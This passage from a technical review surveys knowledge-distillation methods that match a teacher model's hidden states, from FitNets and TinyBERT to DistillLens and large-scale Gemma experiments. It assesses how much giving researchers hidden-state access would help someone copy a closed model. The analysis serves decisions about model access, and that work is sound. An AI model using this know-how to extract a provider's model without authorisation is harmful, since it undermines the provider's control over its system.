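In another experiment, Ahn and colleagues trained a student to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene, using a teacher trained on the different classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection. With ten pictures per class, the student reached 22.8% by matching the teacher's outputs and 51.0% with VID. Matching hidden layers can thus be far more useful than matching outputs when the outputs do not cover the task. But a student already trained on ImageNet reached 47.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, without a teacher. A copier who starts from a capable public model is in a similar position to that student.

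Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Network Grafting for Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation*, went down to a single picture per class.

| Data | Pictures per class | Outputs | FitNets | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 71.80% | 74.43% | 90.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 87.49% | 88.53% | 92.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.48% | 88.76% | 92.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 37.73% | 41.67% | 64.22% |
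| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 64.03% | 64.13% | 68.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 65.27% | 65.64% | 68.86% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 46.40% | 45.82% | 68.15% |

FitNets scored up to four points higher than output distillation with one picture per class. The lead nearly disappeared with ten pictures per class, and on ImageNet FitNets scored slightly lower. The scores are hard to compare with those in other work. Shen and colleagues' output-only student reached 71.8% with ten pictures in total, while Ahn and colleagues' reached 64.2% with a thousand, so the students or their training must have differed greatly.

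Grafting did far better than either. It replaces one block of the teacher's layers with a student block, trains that block until the combined network gives the teacher's usual answers, and later joins the trained blocks together. The block only has to preserve what the rest of the teacher uses, so it can ignore other detail in the hidden layer. But to train it, the copier has to run the teacher's remaining layers on altered activations and calculate gradients through them. In practice that requires the teacher's weights, so a researcher who only receives hidden states could not do it.

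*Few Sample Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Network Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that needs only the teacher's hidden states. It adds a small linear map after each student block and solves for it by least squares, so that the block's output fits the teacher's. Each cell of the feature grid supplies an equation, so the method needs few pictures. Most of the students were cut-down versions of their teachers, but Li and colleagues also tried random starting weights on handwritten digits. With ten pictures in total, accuracy was 37.9% with labels alone, 86.1% with FitNets and 94.4% with least squares. With 200 pictures, the figures were 86.7%, 96.5% and 97.8%, so the method's lead over labels shrank from 56 points to 11. The test did not include a student trained only on the teacher's outputs, so it is impossible to tell how much of the lead came from the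 hidden layers and how much a student could have learned from the teacher's probabilities.

Some methods use no real pictures. *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks* (2019) creates artificial ones from the teacher's parameters, guided by a model of its output probabilities. *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Soft Targeted Transfer Set Synthesis* (2021) argues for modelling a shallower feature space instead, and describes an earlier method that uses statistics stored in the teacher's normalisation layers. Li and colleagues cite a data-free method that rebuilt training pictures from records of each layer's activity and reached 92.5% on the digits. In their comparison, FitNets reached 94.2% with 20 real pictures. These data-free methods use the teacher's internals mainly to replace missing inputs, and someone copying a language model can usually get inputs from public text.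 The inputs may not have to match the teacher's training data. Li and colleagues restored a cut-down CIFAR-10 student to 90.17% with 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and to 90.15% with 100 from CIFAR-100.

### Re-evaluations since 2025

The early gains over students trained only on outputs were often smaller than the effect of better training. *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs* (Balachandran and Prashant, 2026) therefore pairs each student that matches hidden layers with one that has the same teacher, starting weights and training schedule but uses only the labels and logits. Both students train on all of CIFAR-100.

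Adding a FitNets-style loss made the student worse in all 15 pairs. The average drop was 1.18 percentage points for a family of residual networks and 0.39 for MobileNetV2, a compact design for phones. With attention transfer, the residual networks did 0.25 points worse on average, but MobileNetV2 did 0.62 points better. In these tests, the student trained on the hint and the logits together, while Romero and colleagues had used the hint first. The tests also don't show how the methods perform when data is scarce. On a full training set, Ahn and colleagues had also found FitNets-style matching slightly worse than matching outputs.

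The results depended heavily on the weight of the added loss. For the smallest student, attention transfer made almost no difference at β = 10 and lowered accuracy by 6.8 points at β = 10,000. Small programming choices can change this weight without anyone noticing. Balachandran and Prashant at first summed the differences over a 32-by-32 map instead of averaging them, which made the loss 1,024 times too large. The loss can also fall without the student learning. In an early FitNets test, the hint loss fell from 0.175 to 0.0073 while the student's weights were frozen, because the regressor learned to output values near zero. Even when the student does match the teacher more closely, its accuracy may not improve. On selected pictures, attention transfer brought a student's maps about 32 times closer to the teacher's, but that student was on average 0.24 points less accurate than with logits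 alone.

Balachandran and Prashant found that, among students of equal depth, the FitNets loss did more harm as width increased. We would expect less harm in wider students if matching a hidden layer overloads small ones, as Romero and colleagues warned it could. Balachandran and Prashant suggest that a wider student's regressor forces it to reproduce more of the teacher's layer, but they did not test this.

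Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about hidden layers. They trained most of the student only on four of the teacher's layers, and used the labels only for the final classifier. This improved accuracy by up to 15% over standard methods across three image datasets. Similarly, adding the teacher's outputs to VID had reduced its accuracy from 81.6% to 78.5% with 100 images per class.

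The method depends on choosing the right layers. Cooper and colleagues scored every teacher layer on how well it separates the classes, how much variety it preserves within each class and how compactly it does so. When they used the usual layers instead, the student failed to learn in 6 of 12 cases but did better in two others than with the layers they had chosen. *Function-Consistent Feature Distillation* (2023) describes methods that instead train one student layer on several teacher layers, with learned weights for each pair. Both approaches assume the copier can see most of the teacher's layers. Such methods also take more computing power and memory, which according to *Local Dense Logit Relations for Enhanced Knowledge Distillation* (2025) has moved research towards logits.

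Cooper and colleagues' method outperformed competing methods that were given nearly five times as much training, but their baselines may have been weak in other ways. Their best MobileNetV2 scored 73.36% on CIFAR-100. Balachandran and Prashant adapted the network to small pictures, and theirs reached 73.25% when trained on labels alone and 75.47% with logits. The adaptation alone had added 4.5 points to the label-only score. This shows how easily a baseline can be several points too low, but not that logits are better, because the teachers and training also differed.

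Cooper and colleagues' method had its smallest relative advantage when teacher and student were both vision transformers, which process patches of a picture much as a language model processes tokens. In the convolutional teachers, the quality score dropped in the last layers, so the outputs had lost information that earlier layers still held. In the vision transformer, the score rose through nearly all the layers, and methods that used the logits did about twice as well on it as on the convolutional networks.

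## Matching a transformer student to its teacher layer by layer

A transformer has more parts to match than a convolutional network. A student can match each token's hidden state after every layer, the embeddings that enter the first layer, the attention maps, or the smaller vectors that each attention head computes. Most of these methods date from 2019 and 2020, when researchers wanted smaller versions of BERT. Their usual teacher, BERT-base, has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers, 12 attention heads in each layer and 109 million parameters. Engineers train it on general text and then fine-tune a copy for each task. Two tasks from GLUE, a standard set, are MNLI and CoLA. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In CoLA, it judges whether a sentence is grammatical.

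### DistilBERT and Patient Knowledge Distillation

DistilBERT, from 2019, has half as many layers as its teacher and the same width. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *MiniLM*, describe how the student starts with every second layer of the teacher. It then trains on the teacher's token probabilities and on a cosine loss:

loss = 1 − (s · t) / (‖s‖ ‖t‖)

Here s and t are the student's and teacher's hidden states for the same token. The loss compares their directions and ignores their lengths.

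Patient Knowledge Distillation, also from 2019, matches evenly spaced teacher layers while the student learns a particular task. *Improving Language Model Distillation Through Hidden State Matching* (Dasgupta and Cohn, 2025) describes its loss as the squared difference between normalised hidden states. If both vectors have length 1, this is twice the cosine loss. Both methods need a student as wide as its teacher, and they start the student with layers from a trained BERT. A copier who receives only hidden states could not start the student this way.

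### TinyBERT

*TinyBERT* (Jiao, Yin and colleagues, 2019) used linear regressors so that the student could be narrower than its teacher. The student has four layers, hidden states of 312 numbers and 14.5 million parameters. Its training combines four losses.

| Target | Loss |
|---|---|
| Starting vectors, E | MSE(E_S W_e, E_T) |
| Hidden states, H | MSE(H_S W_h, H_T) |
| Attention scores, A | (1/h) Σᵢ MSE(Aᵢ_S, Aᵢ_T) |
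| Logits, z | CE(z_T/t, z_S/t) |

The subscripts S and T stand for student and teacher, MSE is the mean squared difference, W_e and W_h are the regressors, and h is the number of heads. CE is the cross-entropy between the two models' probabilities, which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount the student cannot change. Attention scores are the numbers that softmax turns into an attention map. Jiao and colleagues found that the student learned faster and better from the scores than from the map.

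A layer map g assigns each student layer a teacher layer to learn from. Jiao and colleagues chose g(m) = 3m, so each student layer has to learn the combined transformation of three teacher layers. They also tried using only the top four or the bottom four teacher layers.

| Student layer | Evenly spaced | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
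| Average score | 75.6 | 70.9 | 71.3 |

The average covers CoLA, a paraphrase test and two versions of MNLI. Most of the difference comes from CoLA, where the student scored 50.8 with even spacing, 35.9 with the top layers and 38.5 with the bottom ones. On the other three tests, even spacing led by less than two points on average.

The student first trained to match everything except the logits, making three passes over 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. It then trained for each task with a fine-tuned BERT as its teacher. For this stage, Jiao and colleagues created up to 20 variants of each training example by replacing words. They also left out parts of the method to measure how much each contributed.

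| Left out | Average score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.6 | |
| Starting vectors | 74.1 | 1.5 |
| Logits | 73.5 | 2.1 |
| Hidden states | 72.9 | 2.7 |
| Attention scores | 71.0 | 4.6 |
| Hidden states and attention scores | 56.3 | 19.3 |
| Wikipedia stage | 72.5 | 3.1 |
| Task-specific distillation | 68.5 | 7.1 |
| Extra task examples | 68.4 | 7.2 |

The 19-point drop greatly overstates how much a student gains from matching the teacher's internals as well as its outputs. Without hidden states and attention scores, the student matched only the starting vectors during the Wikipedia stage, so nothing trained the layers above them. An ordinary output-only student would have learned to predict words at that stage. The extra examples, which a copier could also use in output-only distillation, contributed more than either the hidden states or the attention scores alone.

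Jiao and colleagues' results also include a better output-only baseline, a small BERT that went through ordinary pre-training and then learned each task from a teacher's outputs. It averaged 81.2 on the seven GLUE scores available for all the six-layer, 67-million-parameter students, compared with 80.1 for DistilBERT, 80.7 for Patient Knowledge Distillation and 82.9 for TinyBERT. The output-only student beat two of the three methods that used hidden states, and TinyBERT's 1.7-point lead over it includes the benefit of TinyBERT's extra examples.

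### MiniLM

Wang, Wei and colleagues avoided both the layer map and the regressor. Each attention head turns every token's hidden state into three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives the attention score between them. The head then averages the tokens' values, using the attention map as weights. MiniLM matches the attention map of the teacher's last layer and a second table, the value relation:

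R = softmax(V Vᵀ / √d)

V holds one value vector per token and d is the length of each vector. The relation therefore describes how similar the tokens' values are to one another. For a passage of n tokens, the complete loss is

loss = (1/hn) × Σ [KL(A_T ‖ A_S) + KL(R_T ‖ R_S)]

where A is now the attention map and the sum runs over all heads and all rows of the tables.

Suppose a passage has two tokens, whose values in one of the teacher's heads are (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0). The dot product of each value with itself is 4, and with the other value it is 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2 and 0, which softmax turns into 0.881 and 0.119. A student whose values are the single numbers 1 and −1 gets dot products of 1 and −1, which softmax also turns into 0.881 and 0.119. The value part of the loss is therefore zero, even though the teacher's vectors have four entries and the student's have one.

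The two models still need the same number of attention heads, a restriction that *LEAF* (2025) also notes for TinyBERT. In *MiniLMv2*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2020) removed this restriction. They matched relations among queries, keys and values, and tested different teacher layers instead of always using the last.

In Wang, Wei and colleagues' comparison of released six-layer models, MiniLM averaged 80.4 across eight tests, compared with 79.1 for TinyBERT, 75.2 for DistilBERT and 81.5 for the teacher, so matching one layer was apparently enough. But the comparison does not show that MiniLM's targets are better, because its student trained on up to 210 billion tokens, while the TinyBERT paper's procedure covers 7.5 billion words. Someone who receives only hidden states also could not use MiniLM's method directly, because calculating queries, keys and values from them requires the layer's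 weights.

Engineers still use these losses for small encoders. *GoiBERT* (2026), for example, matches hidden states and attention maps to train compact Vietnamese models, with a separate regressor for each layer.

### Which layers to pair

TinyBERT's results suggest that the layer map matters, at least on CoLA. In *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, Yu, Wen and Mou (2025) trained three-layer students from 12-layer teachers, adding the hidden-state loss to logit distillation. They compared four layer maps, including some that ought to fail. One map paired evenly spaced layers in order, one reversed that order, one shuffled it, and one paired every student layer with the teacher's middle layer. Each student started either from random weights or from copies of the teacher's layers. The table shows accuracy for MNLI. For English–Romanian translation and DART,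 a task of turning structured data into sentences, it shows BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text.

| Layer map | MNLI, random | MNLI, copied | Translation, random | Translation, copied | DART, random | DART, copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 63.2 | 77.4 | 8.0 | 22.4 | 38.8 | 46.3 |
| In order | 72.5 | 79.7 | 18.1 | 22.7 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
| Reversed | 69.3 | 79.2 | 17.2 | 21.6 | 33.1 | 48.5 |
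| Shuffled | 71.2 | 79.3 | 16.7 | 22.0 | 32.7 | 48.2 |
| All to middle | 74.0 | 79.4 | 17.2 | 21.9 | 33.9 | 47.1 |

The reversed map did nearly as well as the ordered one. Yu and colleagues explain this by measuring the angle between the directions from a student's hidden state to two different teacher layers. The angle is usually acute, so matching either layer moves the student roughly the same way.

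This is hard to explain if hidden states help by splitting a deep network into shallow problems, because a student that was learning the teacher's intermediate steps should do badly when it gets them in reverse. The benefit may instead come largely from learning a general representation of text, which a student with random weights lacks. On MNLI, copying the teacher's layers into the student raised the score by 14 points without any matching. Matching in order then added only 2.3 points, compared with 9.3 for a student that started from random weights. Nine-layer students that started from copied layers scored 84.2 without matching and 84.1 with it.

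The order mattered more at six layers, where the ordered map raised MNLI accuracy from 82.1 to 83.5 and none of the others reached more than 82.3. *CompoDistill* (2025), which matches attention in language models that also process images, also found that results differed between maps, and matching groups of layers worked best. Matching can also do harm. When the student started from random weights, every map lowered its DART score by about five points or more, and Yu and colleagues suspect overfitting.

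### Regressors and similarity measures

A squared-error loss on hidden states depends on their scale, which is why Guigon and colleagues rescaled theirs. BERT normalises each token's vector in every layer, so TinyBERT could compare hidden states directly.

Dasgupta and Cohn replaced the regressor with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity that works for vectors of different widths:

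CKA = ‖C_TS‖² / (‖C_TT‖ ‖C_SS‖), loss = 1 − √CKA

C_TS is the table of covariances between each dimension of the teacher's hidden states and each dimension of the student's. C_TT and C_SS are the corresponding tables for the teacher alone and the student alone, and ‖C‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating the student's hidden states or multiplying them all by a constant does not change it.

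Suppose the teacher's hidden states for four tokens are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the student has only one number per token. If it copies the first dimension, CKA is 16/(4√17) = 0.97 and the loss is 0.015. If it copies the second, CKA is 1/√17 = 0.24 and the loss is 0.51. Like squared error, CKA therefore rewards copying the dimensions that vary most.

Dasgupta and Cohn tested the loss on models that write summaries and translations. Every student in the table below also learned from the teacher's token probabilities. The summary scores are ROUGE-2, which measures shared word pairs, and the translation scores are BLEU.

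| Task and student size | No hidden-state loss | Linear regressor | CKA | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 80 million | 13.5 | 12.7 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Summaries, 239 million | 20.3 | 20.7 | 21.3 | 21.8 |
| Translation, 122 million | 8.8 | 8.0 | 18.7 | 27.0 |
| Translation, 173 million | 19.8 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 27.0 |
| Translation, 300 million | 23.6 | 24.6 | 26.3 | 27.0 |

The linear regressor made the smallest students worse, while CKA improved all of them. The smallest translation model gained 9.9 points, which is exceptional because it had barely learned to translate without CKA. The translation students had first trained on only a million texts of at most 512 tokens each. With a three-billion-parameter teacher, CKA added 1.2 to 1.9 points. The linear regressor never converged, and two of the four students trained with CKA converged only when they started from another student's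 weights.

Dasgupta and Cohn added their losses without adjusting the weights. This puts the linear regressor at a disadvantage because its loss depends on the scale of the hidden states, while the CKA loss does not. Part of CKA's lead may therefore come from better scaling. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), which uses CKA to train language models stored at 4-bit precision, continually adjusts the CKA term's weight to keep that term as large as the logit loss.

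### DistillLens

Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, compare hidden states by their effect on the next token. They use the logit lens, an interpretability technique that treats a middle layer as if it were the last:

p = softmax(W h)

Here h is the hidden state after a middle layer and W is the model's output matrix. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which usually becomes more accurate from layer to layer. DistillLens calculates these probabilities for paired layers of the teacher and student, each with its own output matrix, and compares them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

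JSD = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

Dhakal and colleagues chose this symmetric measure to penalise a student for giving a token either too much or too little probability. They average it over the paired layers and add it to an ordinary distillation loss on the final output. The comparison needs no regressor, but the two models must share a vocabulary, and the copier needs the teacher's output matrix as well as its hidden states.

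Two GPT-2 students, with 120 million and 340 million parameters, learned from a GPT-2 teacher with 1.5 billion. A third student, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, learned from a Llama model with 6.7 billion. All three trained on about 15,000 instructions with answers. The scores are ROUGE-L averages over five sets of instructions. ROUGE-L counts wording shared with a reference answer.

| Student | Logit distillation | Best other output-only loss | Squared error on hidden states | DistillLens | Teacher |
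|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 million | 17.20 | 17.64 | 20.38 | 21.12 | 23.52 |
| 340 million | 20.42 | 21.04 | 21.26 | 23.72 | 23.52 |
| 1.1 billion | 23.82 | 24.56 | – | 25.48 | 26.56 |

The gain over logit distillation shrinks from 3.9 points for the smallest student to 1.7 for the largest. Dhakal and colleagues also tested the method from *Beyond Logits* (2025), which matches the layers and the change from one layer to the next. It scored 17.94 and 20.98 with the two GPT-2 students, below plain squared error.

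For the smallest student, the number of matched layers had an irregular effect.

| Middle layers matched | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 17.56 | 20.62 | 20.20 | 20.00 | 20.04 | 21.12 | 20.60 |

The score peaks when the student matches five layers, but matching a single middle layer provides 86% of the gain. Giving researchers only one layer would therefore do little to hinder someone copying the model with this method. Five evenly spaced layers did slightly better than the first five or the last five, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that the choice of layers matters little.

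A stronger output-only method removes most of the advantage of matching middle layers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives them, so it learns to recover from its own mistakes. MiniLLM, one such method, scored 21.32 with the 120-million-parameter student, slightly more than DistillLens, but took longer to train. Combining the two scored 21.86, so matching the middle layers added about half a point.

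ROUGE-L may also exaggerate the improvement. Nearly three-quarters of the smallest student's gain comes from two of the five instruction sets. On the other three, Dhakal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers out of 100, and the grades rose by only 0.5 to 1.1 points over the same baseline. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning rose more clearly, from 52.0 to 55.5 across all five sets.

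### From small encoders to large generative models

The results on BERT are a poor guide to copying a frontier model. A BERT model fine-tuned for MNLI returns only three probabilities for each pair of sentences, so its outputs, like those of a CIFAR-10 classifier, contain far less information than a generative model's. The GLUE tasks are also small, with between 2,500 and 393,000 training examples, and in vision, matching hidden layers helped most when training data was scarce. A generative student also has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes, while an encoder only classifies the text it is given.

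Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, argue that a generative model's output can be a poor training target for a student. On reasoning tasks, the model's hidden states may represent the right answer while the format of the prompt distorts its output probabilities. Brown and Russell instead train small probes to predict the answer from the teacher's hidden states, then train the student on the probes' predictions. This method doesn't require mapping the teacher's layers to the student's or matching their widths, but it only works for tasks with answers that a probe can learn to predict.

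Directly matching hidden states has had mixed results in generative models. Guigon and colleagues found no consistent gain in their tests. They knew of only one earlier experiment on models that generate text from left to right, and the student in that experiment started with some of the teacher's layers.

Training a student only to match hidden states can fail to produce a usable language model, even when those states contain the necessary information. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) uses perplexity to compare ways of distilling Qwen3-1.7B. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens. Students that learned from the top 1,024 logits, or from logits recalculated from stored hidden states, reached perplexities between 18.3 and 18.6. A student that matched the hidden states directly ended at 83,248, even though its training loss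 had fallen.

*OPRD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden-state matching with output-only distillation in reasoning models, using answers the students had written themselves. Hidden-state matching gave both a good result and a bad one, depending on how closely the teacher and student were related. In the first experiment, the teacher was a further-trained version of the student, so their hidden states were already very similar. Matching all 28 layers raised the student's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 32.9% to 49.8%. The best output-only method reached 47.1%, and the teacher scored 50.8%. On two other mathematics tests, the hidden-state student led by 0.6 and 2.1 points.

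In the second experiment, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The models differ in width and depth, so Yang and colleagues matched them through fixed linear maps. The student's average over the three tests rose from 2.8% to 11.2% with hidden states and to 15.3% with output-only distillation. Further training on outputs raised the hidden-state student's average to 13.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the hidden-state student's shortfall against output-only distillation to the output matrix, which hidden-state matching does not train.

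A third teacher, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, had a different vocabulary from the student. Matching token probabilities failed, but matching hidden states raised the average from 2.8% to 5.0%. Someone copying a closed model could still train on its text, which does not require a shared vocabulary. Their student would also usually be unrelated to the teacher, so the second and third experiments are more relevant to this case than the first.

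## Students trained from random weights

A student that starts from random weights can come to resemble its teacher only through training, so it is a cleaner test than the BERT students that began with copies of their teachers' layers. Guigon and colleagues at Google DeepMind believe they ran the first open study of hidden-state distillation to train left-to-right language models from scratch. Their teacher was the Gemma model with 3.4 billion parameters, and their students had 123 million and 735 million.

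All the models trained on C4, a collection of about 150 billion tokens of English web text. The teacher used 106 billion tokens, the smaller student about 108 billion and the larger student about 168 billion.

### Two ways to add a hidden state

The baseline student learned from the text and the teacher's logits together:

loss = (1 − α) L_text + α L_logits

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the token that actually comes next, and L_logits is the distillation loss on the teacher's 128 likeliest tokens. Guigon and colleagues set α to 0.7 or 0.9. They also stored one hidden state per token from the middle of the teacher and compared it with one from the middle of the student:

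L_hidden = MSE(t/‖t‖, r(s)/‖r(s)‖)

Here t is the teacher's hidden state after layer 17, s is the student's after layer 9 or 13, and r is a regressor.

The joint method adds γ L_hidden to the baseline loss throughout training, with γ set to 0.05 or 0.1. The two-phase method follows FitNets. The lower half of the student first trains on L_hidden alone, using 1% to 5% of the compute, and the whole student then trains on the baseline loss.

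Every student of a given size had the same compute budget, but the number of training tokens varied because some methods use more compute per token. The table gives this compute for the smaller student. It excludes the teacher's compute because the researchers had already stored the teacher's outputs.

| Training | Operations per token | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text and logits | 6 × 100 million + 6 × 640 × 32,000 = 723 million | 1 |
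| Joint method | 723 million + 20 million = 743 million | 1.027 |
| Hint phase of the two-phase method | 3 × 100 million + 20 million = 320 million | 0.442 |

The student's layers contain about 100 million weights and its output matrix 640 × 32,000, and the regressor uses the other 20 million operations. The hint phase takes less than half as much computation as normal training because it uses only the lower layers and skips the output matrix. In a large model, the output matrix accounts for a much smaller share of the computation. For a student with 27 billion parameters, Guigon and colleagues put the ratio of hint-phase to normal computation at 0.5001.

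Someone copying a closed model may care more about teacher data than about compute. On that measure, a comparison at equal compute slightly favours the two-phase method, because its student processes more tokens. A student that uses 5% of its compute budget on hints can process 5.4/0.442 = 12.2 billion tokens in the first phase and 102.6 billion in the second. The total is 114.8 billion, about 6% more than the baseline student processes. The joint student processes about 105 billion, or 3% fewer than the baseline.

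### Results

Guigon and colleagues measured log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of perplexity, on C4 text held out from training. They also ran five tests on the models, covering common sense, elementary science and word prediction. The table shows each method's results at its best settings, with the error rate averaged over the five tests.

| Training | C4, 123 million | C4, 735 million | Errors, 123 million | Errors, 735 million |
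|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 3.063 | 2.639 | 49.6% | 39.7% |
| Text and logits | 3.005 | 2.609 | 47.9% | 38.3% |
| Joint | 3.005 | 2.608 | 47.7% | 38.5% |
| Two-phase | 3.000 | 2.607 | 48.2% | 38.6% |
| Teacher | 2.397 | 2.397 | 32.5% | 32.5% |

The two-phase method lowered perplexity by 0.5% for the smaller student (from 20.19 to 20.09) and by 0.2% for the larger one (from 13.59 to 13.56). These reductions closed less than 1% of each student's remaining gap to the teacher's log-perplexity. The method did not make the students better at the tests, and the two-phase student did worse than the logit student in seven of the ten comparisons on individual tests.

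The effect on C4 was small but very consistent. Guigon and colleagues trained 48 two-phase students at various settings, each with a matching logit student. The two-phase student's log-perplexity was lower in 44 pairs, the same in three, and 0.001 higher in one. The advantage did not extend to Wikipedia text, where the two-phase student was better in 17 pairs, equal in five and worse in 26.

The joint method never beat logits on C4 in its 24 pairs with the smaller student. With the larger student, it did so in 11 of 24 pairs, by at most 0.002. The hidden-state loss may have been too weak to matter. The squared difference between two vectors of length 1 is at most 4. Averaging over the teacher's 2,560 dimensions, as the formula implies, reduces this to 0.0016, and multiplying by γ = 0.1 reduces it to 0.00016. The text loss alone contributes about 0.9. This problem doesn't affect the two-phase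 method, because its first phase uses no other loss.

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), however, provides some independent support for the joint result. In its experiments, a student with hidden states of 896 numbers learned from a teacher with hidden states of 1,536, through a linear regressor for each matched layer. Adding the hidden-state loss to the logit loss made no difference beyond noise. The student started as a working model, but training it on the hidden-state loss alone raised its perplexity above a million.

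Guigon and colleagues did not repeat their runs with different random starting weights, so it is unclear how reliable a gain of 0.005 is. The regularity across 48 pairs makes pure chance unlikely. But Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* that the benefit of one of their methods varied by up to 0.008 between starting weights.

They also improved a method that uses only the teacher's outputs. For the first 30% of training, they blended pairs of neighbouring tokens into single inputs and trained the student on the teacher's predictions for them. Log-perplexity fell by 0.025 for a student with 135 million parameters and by 0.020 for one with 500 million. These students trained on only 4.2 and 10 billion tokens, so the gains are not directly comparable with those from hints. An outsider would also need an interface that accepts blended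 tokens, and ordinary text interfaces do not.

### Why earlier studies found larger gains

Most earlier studies gave every student the same number of tokens, even when matching hidden states took more compute per token. Guigon and colleagues suggest that this made matching hidden states look more effective than it was, but their own figures make this a weak explanation. The joint method takes only 2.7% more compute per token, and a run 2.7% longer would not produce gains as large as DistillLens's 3.9 points. For a copier with limited teacher data, an equal number of tokens is the fairer comparison anyway.

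Poorly tuned baselines are a better explanation. Guigon and colleagues argue that researchers tend to tune the method they propose more carefully than the logit distillation they compare it with. Guigon's team tried three learning rates, which control the size of each training step, and showed the effect of tuning the baseline poorly.

| Learning rate | Best logit score, 123 million | Average gain from hints | Best logit score, 735 million | Average gain from hints |
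|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.481 | 0.012 | 2.730 | 0.016 |
| 0.0004 | 3.036 | 0.010 | 2.612 | 0.004 |
| 0.0016 | 3.005 | 0.003 | 2.609 | 0.001 |

Hints helped the larger student about 16 times as much at the worst learning rate as at the best. The best rate was also the highest tested, so the logit students might have improved further at a higher one. Still, a gain of 0.016 reduces perplexity by only 1.6%, so tuning alone cannot explain the large improvements in some earlier work.

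The table also fits Guigon and colleagues' explanation that the remaining gain comes from the head start hints give the student. A student with a low learning rate has made less progress by the end of its run, so more of the head start remains. Most of the benefit came from a very short hint phase. Using 1% of the compute for hints gave the larger student the same average gain as using 4%, and gave the smaller one about three-quarters of the gain from 5%. That 1% is about 2.4 billion tokens.

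Guigon and colleagues also offer the type of model and the stage of training as explanations. Earlier work mostly used encoders that had already learned language, so their hidden states were well organised before matching began. There is some evidence for this in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026), where students made from the teacher's own layers did 2–3% better with hidden states and logits than with logits alone. But Yu and colleagues found the opposite on MNLI, where students with random weights gained far more than students with copied layers. The type of model cannot be the whole explanation either, because DistillLens improved GPT-2 students, which generate text from left to right.

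The amount of training data fits these results better than the explanations Guigon and colleagues give. The gains on MNLI and with DistillLens came with small training sets, and in the VID experiments on images, the advantage over training on outputs nearly disappeared as the number of images grew. Guigon and colleagues' students trained on more than 100 billion tokens, with the teacher's probabilities for each. By the end, they had probably learned from the logits most of what they could have learned from the hidden state.

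Guigon and colleagues suggest that a method designed for small image classifiers may need a different loss or regressor to work well in a transformer. This is hard to rule out because they tested one way of comparing vectors, and Dasgupta and Cohn found that CKA worked much better than a linear regressor. Adding more layers seems less promising, since a single middle layer provided most of the gain in DistillLens.

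Hidden states can also be enough to train a student from random weights when the task is easier. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), the teachers run the same layers several times, and a two-layer student of the same width learns to reproduce the teacher's hidden state after five passes. With the hidden-state loss alone, a student that started from random weights averaged 45.45 on a set of tests, and one that started from the teacher's weights averaged 46.88. Neither score measures how well a student would have done with logits.

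### How far the result applies to a closed model

Guigon and colleagues' students all had the teacher's logits, so the experiment measures what one middle hidden state adds to the logits. If a provider that normally returns only text gave a researcher the final hidden state, it would in effect give away the logits too. Adding logits to ordinary text lowered perplexity by 5.6% for the smaller student and 3.0% for the larger one, more than ten times the additional gain from hints. A copier could also train on text the teacher had written, which the experiment did not include.

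The students could also learn almost everything the teacher could provide from the text itself. The teacher had trained on the same collection, and the larger student eventually trained on more of it than the teacher had. A frontier model has learned from private data and extensive post-training, so its outputs and hidden states can both contain knowledge that public text lacks. The experiment cannot show whether outputs or hidden states would transfer that knowledge more efficiently.

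The students were small, and the best-case gain fell from 0.005 at the smaller size to 0.002 at the larger. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect a bigger benefit in larger students. A bigger benefit is more likely in short runs, where a head start should matter most. Guigon and colleagues trained every student for the full budget, so their results do not show how many tokens the hints would save someone training on only a few billion.

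### Hidden states as inputs and as targets

A small model can also use a large model's hidden states as inputs instead of training targets. Engineers do this in speculative decoding, a way to make a large model write faster without changing what it writes:

1. A small draft model proposes several tokens, giving each a probability q.
2. The large model, called the target model, processes all of them in one pass and calculates its own probability p for each.
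3. It accepts each token in turn with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it draws a replacement and discards the rest of the draft.

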